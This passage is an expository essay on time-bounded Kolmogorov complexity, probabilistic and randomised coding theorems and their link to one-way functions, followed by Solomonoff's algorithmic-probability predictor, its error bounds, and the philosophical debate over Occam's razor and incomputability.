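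Hu and colleagues prove that one can save noticeably more than log n bits on these strings, even for only infinitely many n, if and only if EXP differs from BPP. EXP is the class of problems that programs can solve in exponential time, and BPP is the class that programs that flip coins can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most researchers expect the two classes to differ, but nobody had proved it when Hu and colleagues wrote. Proving even a very weak coding theorem for Kt would therefore settle a major open problem.

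### Random bits that both sides can read

The obstacle disappears if the encoder and the decoder share a string w of t random bits. The probabilistic complexity pK^t(x) is the smallest k such that, for at least two thirds of all possible w, some k-bit program prints x within t steps when given w. The program may depend on w.

Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022), in *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that if a sampler with running time T prints x with probability at least δ, then

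pK^t(x) ≤ log(1/δ) + a term of order log T,

where t is polynomial in T. The theorem needs no unproven assumption and covers every distribution that a program can sample efficiently.

The idea is to generate a long list of toss sequences from w, one of which will probably lead to x. The description then only has to give that sequence's position in the list. A list of about 1/δ truly random sequences would work, but with δ = 2^(-100) the list would be far too long to write into w. Lu and colleagues instead use a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a long one that a certain class of tests cannot distinguish from a random one.

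A simpler list also works. The T-bit strings form a finite field, so we can add and multiply them and always get another T-bit string. Let w consist of two random T-bit strings a and b, and let entry number v in the list be a · v + b. The list depends on only 2T random bits, but any two entries are independent of each other. If the list has 4/δ entries, we expect at least four to lead to x. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its average, needs only independence between pairs. It shows that the chance that no entry leads to x is at most 1/4, so at least three quarters of all w are suitable.

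In the example with δ = 2^(-100), the list has 2^102 entries, and the description consists of a 102-bit position, the sampler and the number T. The decoder computes one entry and runs the sampler once.

The public string cannot contain information about x, because it is chosen without regard to x and most choices have to work. Lu and colleagues show that K(x) is at most pK^t(x) plus a term of order log n. Most strings also remain incompressible, because for any fixed w there are far fewer short programs than strings.

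The theorem gives a version of Levin's result for limited time. Let Q^t(x) be the probability that U prints x within t steps when its input is coin tosses. Running U in this way is a sampler, so pK with a somewhat larger time limit is at most −log Q^t(x) plus a term of order log t. In the other direction, a sampler can choose a random w, a random length k and a random k-bit program, and run the program with w. If pK^t(x) = k, this sampler prints x with probability at least about 2^(-k)/n. The description length of x and −log of its probability therefore agree up to terms of order log n, provided that each side may use polynomially more time than the other.

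Lu and colleagues use this to remove the assumption from another result of Antunes and Fortnow. It concerns problems that are easy on average, meaning that they can be solved in polynomial time on average for every distribution with an efficient sampler. For any polynomial limit t, some algorithm solves such a problem on each input x in time

2^(O(pK^t(x) − K(x) + log n)).

The difference pK^t(x) − K(x), called computational depth, is the number of bits that unlimited time would save in describing x. A random string has almost no depth, so the algorithm handles it quickly. Only inputs with short descriptions that take a long time to unpack can be hard for it.

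The proof doesn't work for a sampler that runs on a quantum computer, because there is no sequence of coin tosses for the decoder to replay. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) gives a decoder that takes about √(1/δ) runs of the sampler, or 2^50 if δ is 2^(-100). It conjectures that a decoder can run in polynomial time.

### Randomised programs and one-way functions

Public random bits are an awkward assumption for data compression, because the sender and the receiver would have to share them in advance. The randomised complexity rK^t(x) avoids this. It is the length of the shortest program that tosses its own coins and prints x within t steps with probability at least 2/3. The program is the same whatever the tosses, so

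pK^t(x) ≤ rK^t(x) ≤ K^t(x).

Levin's measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. For this measure, Lu and colleagues proved a coding theorem that is within a factor of 2 of the ideal log(1/δ) bits, where δ is the probability that the sampler outputs x. Their decoder runs the sampler about 1/δ times to get a list of candidates that very likely includes x, then uses a short fingerprint to pick out x. The simplest fingerprint is a random prime together with the remainder when x is divided by it, which takes 2 log(1/δ) bits. A better construction takes about log(1/δ) bits. The 1/δ runs add another log(1/δ) for time, so the total is about 2 log(1/δ). Under a strong assumption about the security of cryptography, no efficient encoder can improve on the factor of 2.

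With a polynomial time limit, 1/δ runs are usually too many. Nobody had proved the theorem for rK^t and all samplers as of October 2026, when *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveyed the field. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Hirahara, Lu and Nanashima, 2024) gives the best result for particular distributions. It applies if a fast randomised program can estimate the probability of each bit of x from the bits before it.

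In arithmetic coding, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities that the first bit is 0 or 1. It keeps the part that matches the first bit of x, divides that part in the same way for the second bit, and so on. The final interval has width δ, the probability of x, and about log(1/δ) bits are enough to identify it. The decoder repeats the divisions to recover x.

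A randomised predictor may estimate a probability as 0.7499 for the encoder and 0.7502 for the decoder, so the two divide the line at different points and decoding can fail. Hirahara and colleagues let the encoder add a small random shift to every estimate and round the result to a coarse grid. For most shifts, both sides round to the same values, and recording the shift adds only about log n bits to the description.

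Rounding is too crude for bits with a very small probability, so the encoder records their positions separately, using about log n bits for each. A bit with probability below n^(-c) contributes more than c log n to log(1/δ), so for large c recording its position adds proportionally little. Therefore, for every ε > 0, there is a polynomial t such that rK^t(x) is at most (1 + ε) log(1/δ) + O(log n). Such improbable bits are rare in a typical output, and for most x the factor 1 + ε can be dropped.

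Whether every sampler has such a predictor depends on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if a fast program can compute it, but no fast program, given f(y) for a random y, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to f(y). Multiplying two large primes is the traditional candidate. Private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it.

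Suppose f is a one-way function, and a sampler picks a random y and prints f(y) followed by y. The sampler is fast, but it has no fast predictor, because a program that could quickly predict the bits of y from f(y) could be used to quickly invert f.

Conversely, if one-way functions do not exist, we can invert samplers. Given the first few bits of x, we find random sequences of tosses that make the sampler print those bits, run the sampler on them, and count how often the next bit is 1. This gives a good predictor for most x. Hirahara and colleagues conclude that, without one-way functions, the coding theorem for rK^t holds for most outputs of every sampler, either at infinitely many lengths n or at all of them, depending on how strictly we define "one-way". K, pK^t and rK^t would also be nearly equal on average.

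The assumption is probably false, but some versions of the theorem require it. Suppose the f in the sampler above never gives two inputs the same output. Then f(y) determines y, so a conditional coding theorem would imply that a program of order log n bits computes y from f(y). There are only polynomially many programs that short, so we could invert f by running them all on f(y) and applying f to each result to check it. Hirahara and colleagues prove that the conditional theorem holds on average if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

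The same is true of finding short descriptions efficiently. If one-way functions exist, some samplers print strings with far less than n bits of entropy that no fast encoder and decoder can shorten by even three bits on average. These strings have short descriptions, because the sampler expands a short random seed into each one, but the seed is hard to recover. The existence of one-way functions therefore does not contradict the unconditional theorem for rK^t, which guarantees only that a short program exists.

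In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if, for a suitable polynomial t, no fast program can estimate K^t(x) reliably enough for random strings x. Our reliance on exponential search to find K^t is therefore probably not just due to a lack of ingenuity.

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (October 2026) starts from compression instead. If one-way functions do not exist, even the weaker kind that need to be hard to invert only at infinitely many input lengths, then any efficient compressor for a distribution yields a next-bit predictor that is almost as good. The abilities to efficiently sample, predict and compress a distribution would then be nearly equivalent.

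### Whether a string will compress further

For a single string, K^t(x) falls from about the length of x to K(x) as the time limit grows, often in sudden drops. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* examines whether the drops found so far help predict later ones. The answer depends on the prior from which the string is drawn, and the paper compares three: the Length Prior, under which random bits spell out the string itself; m, which the paper calls the Algorithmic Prior; and the Speed Prior.

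The paper measures time in stages. Stage j allows each program B(j) steps, where B is the busy beaver function. If the last drop came at stage d and the search has reached stage j, then under the Length Prior and the Algorithmic Prior the probability of another drop is about 2^(-(j−d)), up to a factor that can grow like a power of the string's length. Another drop is therefore more likely if the last one was recent, and the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter.

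Suppose the shortest program found so far has 200 bits and the search has reached stage 99. The paper's formulas then give these values.

| Prior | Probability of another drop, relative to the Length Prior | Expected final complexity if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 198 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 100 | about 150 bits |
| Speed | almost 0 | about 149 bits |

The expected saving under the Algorithmic Prior is about 2,500 times that under the Length Prior. The proof does not establish this comparison, because each probability includes an unspecified factor that could be larger than the ratio of 100 between the two probabilities. The comparison holds only if the factors for the two priors nearly cancel.

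Experiments are therefore important here. Besides enumerating Brainfuck and Rule 110, Vincent Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran 2-tag systems, which repeatedly delete the first two symbols of a string and append a word that depends on the first. They report that the results from all three systems confirm the predicted trends. The experiments use running times that a computer can reach, whereas B(j) soon grows beyond any physically possible time. That growth is the main reason another drop is very unlikely under the Speed Prior, which divides a program's weight by its running time. With realistic running times, the expected progress falls less steeply, according to the paper.

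## Algorithmic probability as a starting point for inference

Solomonoff devised algorithmic probability to supply the prior weights that Bayes's rule needs for prediction. According to Gács and Vitányi, he hoped to overcome shortcomings in the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to use logic to determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Solomonoff treated almost every problem of induction as one of extending a long sequence of symbols. To recognise spam, for example, we can write down old messages, each followed by its correct label, then add the new message and predict its label.

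### Predicting the next bit

If the data so far are x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(x1) / M(x),

where M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal monotone machine begins with x. Of all the coin-toss sequences that make the machine print x, this is the share that make it print a 1 next.

The following monotone machine is not universal, but it is small enough to work out by hand.

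| Tosses begin with | Output | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a copy of all later tosses | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1s forever | 1/4 |
| 110 | 101010... forever | 1/8 |
| 111 | four 1s, then 0s forever | 1/8 |

Each row is a hypothesis about the data, and the last column is its weight before any data arrive. The first hypothesis is that the data are coin tosses, so it gives a string of n bits the probability 2^(-n). Each of the others predicts one sequence with certainty. So M("1") = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4 and M("11") = 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1/2. After a single 1, the probability of another is therefore (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3.

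| Data so far | M of the data | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.67 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 0.88 |
| 111 | 7/16 | 0.93 |
| 1111 | 13/32 | 0.65 |
| 11111 | 17/64 | 0.97 |
| ten 1s | 513/2048 | 0.999 |

The ratio applies Bayes's rule automatically. After 1111, the 13/32 consists of 1/32 from the coin, 8/32 from "1s forever" and 4/32 from "four 1s, then 0s", so these hypotheses now have probabilities of 1/13, 8/13 and 4/13. The probability of a 1 drops because the last hypothesis predicts a 0 next.

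Universal machines behave similarly. Rathmanner and Hutter report in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that after n 1s in a row, the probability that the next bit is 0 is about 2^(-K(n)), up to a constant factor. A shorter program can specify a switch to 0 after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, so the predictor gives a 0 slightly more probability after 1,000,000.

Laplace's rule of succession, by comparison, assumes that the bits are independent, that 1s have an unknown frequency, and that all frequencies from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start. After ten 1s, the rule gives another 1 a probability of 11/12, but it gives a run of a million more only 11/1,000,011, about one in 91,000. However many 1s appear, it gives zero probability to the 1s continuing forever, because it gives no weight at the start to a frequency of exactly 100 percent. On the small machine, the probability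 that the 1s continue forever is already 512/513.

On a universal machine, every distribution μ that can be approximated from below starts with a weight of at least about 2^(-K(μ)). Some programs print x and then nothing further, so the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them to sum to 1.

### A bound on the total error

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if the data come from a computable distribution μ, the predictions converge to the true probabilities, and the total expected squared error is finite. The proof uses only dominance and one standard inequality.

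Suppose we charge a predictor −log q bits whenever it has given probability q to the bit that then occurs. A prediction of 1/2 costs one bit, and a correct prediction made with certainty costs nothing. The ratios that M uses multiply together to give M(x), so its total charge on a string x is −log M(x). Someone who knew μ would pay −log μ(x). Since M(x) is at least 2^(-K(μ)) · μ(x), up to a constant factor,

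−log M(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ) + a constant,

for every string x, however long. Not knowing the source therefore costs at most about K(μ) bits in total.

We can now convert this charge into an error. If the true probability of a 1 is p and the predictor gives it q, the average extra charge is at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and Pinsker's inequality puts this at 2(p − q)²/ln 2 or more. Adding up over all predictions, we find that the expected total of (p − q)² is at most

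(ln 2 / 2) · (K(μ) + a constant) ≈ 0.35 · K(μ) + a constant.

For the earlier coin, which lands heads 90 percent of the time, K(μ) is at most 100 bits, so the total squared error is at most about 35, plus the constant. An error of 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so on average at most about 3,500 predictions can be that far off, even if the coin is tossed forever. Rathmanner and Hutter add the errors for both symbols, which doubles the bound to about 69.

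If a 100-bit program prints a fixed sequence, the predictor's total logarithmic loss on that sequence is at most 100 bits plus a constant. The predictor loses at least one bit whenever it gives the wrong bit a higher probability than the right one, so this happens at most 100 times, plus a constant.

The bound does not limit when the errors occur. A source can print 1s for a million steps and then switch to something else. After n bits x, a better bound on the expected future error depends on K(μ|x) + K(n), where K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest description of μ given x. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a source that repeats one image of complexity 1,000,000. The original bound allows about a million errors, but after the first copy almost nothing is left to learn.

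The source does not have to be computable. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability Ω, so no program can compute the true distribution. Laplace's rule is computable and still learns the frequency. Over n tosses it needs about (log n)/2 more bits than the true distribution would, or 10 more for a million tosses. M needs at most a constant number of bits more than Laplace's rule. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves a similar bound for a broad class of statistical models with computable descriptions. The excess grows as λ log n, where λ is half the number of adjustable parameters in well-behaved models.

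### Does this justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's theory gives it a "fundamental justification", because the preference for simplicity follows from treating all programs equally. Suppose every 1,000-bit input has the same weight. A 100-bit program is the beginning of 2^900 of these inputs, and a 200-bit program is the beginning of 2^800, so the shorter program gets 2^100 times as much weight.

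Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that M need not be derived this way. We can replace the fair coin with a biased one, so that a program's weight depends on its bits as well as its length. Across all universal machines, the biased coin produces exactly the same class of predictors as the fair one. These predictors can therefore be described with or without reference to program length.

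The convergence proof does not depend on favoring simple hypotheses either. By the same argument, any list of hypotheses with positive weights w gives a mixture whose cumulative log loss exceeds that of a hypothesis μ on the list by at most −log w(μ). If we exchange the weights of a 10-bit hypothesis and a 1,000-bit one, the new mixture still learns every source on the list. The proof does require the list to contain the source, or something close to it. For M, this amounts to assuming that a computable process generates the data, or at least that some computable method can learn to predict them. This is a substantial assumption about the world, but it does not imply that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

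It is circular to justify Occam's razor by saying that M learns simple sources quickly. This is an advantage only if the sources we meet are simple, which is what the razor was supposed to establish.

Rathmanner and Hutter's stronger answer is that any other reasonable choice of weights gives about the same bound or a worse one. If w is computable, the dominance of m implies that K(μ) is at most −log w(μ) plus a constant. However, the constant depends on w and can be large. If w gives weight 1/2 to some source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, its mixture needs at most one extra bit to encode data from that source, while M may need about 1,000.

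The same inequality weakens the case for the razor in another way. Because the weights sum to at most 1, no computable w can give many complex hypotheses a large weight. Every computable prior, including those that predict badly, therefore favours simplicity in this loose sense, so the preference cannot explain why some priors predict better than others.

The two sides agree that learning requires preferring some sequences over others. If all sequences of a given length are equally likely, the next bit has probability 1/2 of being 1, whatever came before. Rathmanner and Hutter find that assumption absurd for a world as full of structure as ours. Sterkenburg thinks we should ask what structure each learning method assumes and where that assumption holds. Sterkenburg's position is stronger here, because the bound limits the total prediction error made while learning a source but gives no reason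 to expect one source over another.

### A machine with a prejudice

Like complexities, the weights depend on the choice of machine. If we exchange the prefixes 10 and 111 in the small example, "four 1s, then 0s" starts with weight 1/4 and "1s forever" with 1/8, and the probability of another 1 after 1111 falls from 0.65 to 0.35. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. Unless we have a reason to reject the "gruesome" machines described in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the theory cannot justify expecting the next emerald to be green.

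The usual answer is that more data correct the bias. After a fifth 1, the altered machine gives a sixth a probability of 0.94. More generally, the M of any universal machine dominates the M of every other, so by a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, their predictions agree in the long run with probability 1. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors, there are still exceptional sequences on which their predictions never converge.

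Dominance also limits how much the choice of machine matters for finite sequences. If the invariance constant is 100,000 bits, the total log loss of two predictors differs by at most about 100,000 bits on any sequence, or 0.0001 bits per prediction over a billion bits of data. For short sequences this bound is as useless as it is for complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting all existing scientific knowledge before the new data, so that the sequence is never short. This helps when the old records bear on the new question. It does not remove a machine's bias about something the records leave open, such as a high prior probability that the pattern will switch tomorrow.

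### A predictor that nobody can run

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam made a short argument against Carnap that applies to every computable predictor. Given any program that predicts the next bit, we can compute a sequence by running the program and always adding a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program never learns this sequence and has a log loss of at least one bit on every prediction. So no computable predictor learns all computable sequences, and M does so only because its predictions are uncomputable.

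The predictions M(x1)/M(x) are harder to approximate than M itself. A program can approach M(x) from below, but the ratio can move in either direction as both numbers rise. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no other method of approximation from below works. Suppose one did. We could then write down 1s until the approximation showed that the predictor gave the next 1 a probability above 1/2, which must happen because the predictor would learn a sequence that continued with 1s forever. At that point we write a 0 and repeat the process. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, each with a predicted probability below 1/2. The predictor would therefore fail to learn a computable sequence, which is a contradiction. We can still compute estimates that converge to the right prediction, but they may get worse before they get better.

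Solomonoff did not think M's incomputability was a serious obstacle to using it as a standard for anyone who has to compute their predictions. In the abstract of a 2009 paper, collected in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, he promises to show that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". Rathmanner and Hutter compare M with perfect play in chess, which no computer can work out in full but which strong programs approximate by searching part of the tree of moves. Time-limited weightings such as the Speed Prior are computable, at least in principle.

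The comparison with chess is limited because M depends on the choice of universal machine, while the rules of chess alone determine perfect play. Sterkenburg observes that every computable predictor is a finite approximation to M on some universal machine, since we can design the machine to run that predictor first. Advice to approximate M therefore does not rule out any computable predictor until somebody chooses the machine. Even then, every computable approximation fails on some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument.

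*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* adds that a defender who appeals to computable approximations can no longer answer the previous objection by appealing to eventual agreement. Predictors on different universal machines eventually agree because each gives positive weight to everything that the others give positive weight to. Computable approximations need not have this property. For example, if one predictor always gives 0 and 1 equal probability and another is always certain of a 0, they disagree forever on a sequence of 0s.

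The method of mixing does carry over to practice. Context tree weighting, a compression technique, considers all tree-shaped rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of previous bits. There are 458,330 such trees if the limit is five previous bits, and the number is roughly squared with each further bit. A single data structure nevertheless computes the exact weighted average of their predictions. By the argument used for M, the total log loss of this average, in bits, exceeds that of any single tree by at most the length of the tree's description. This guarantee holds for a program that people can run, and it does not depend on how closely the program approximates M.

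### The complexity of a source and the complexity of a string

Prediction gives Kolmogorov complexity a practical meaning, because K(μ) limits the loss, in bits, from not knowing the source μ. Gács and Vitányi report that Jorma Rissanen based the minimum description length principle, a statistical method, on Solomonoff's work. The method chooses the model that minimizes the length of the model's description plus the length of the data's description using that model.

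Defining the complexity of a finite object requires none of the disputed assumptions. For the biased coin, K(μ) is at most 100 bits, but a typical record of 10,000 tosses has a complexity of thousands of bits. The record would have the same complexity if someone had typed it by hand, and that complexity does not commit us to any view about the next toss. The coding theorem and the proof that K is uncomputable also require no assumption about how the world produces data, so someone who rejects Occam's razor can accept both.
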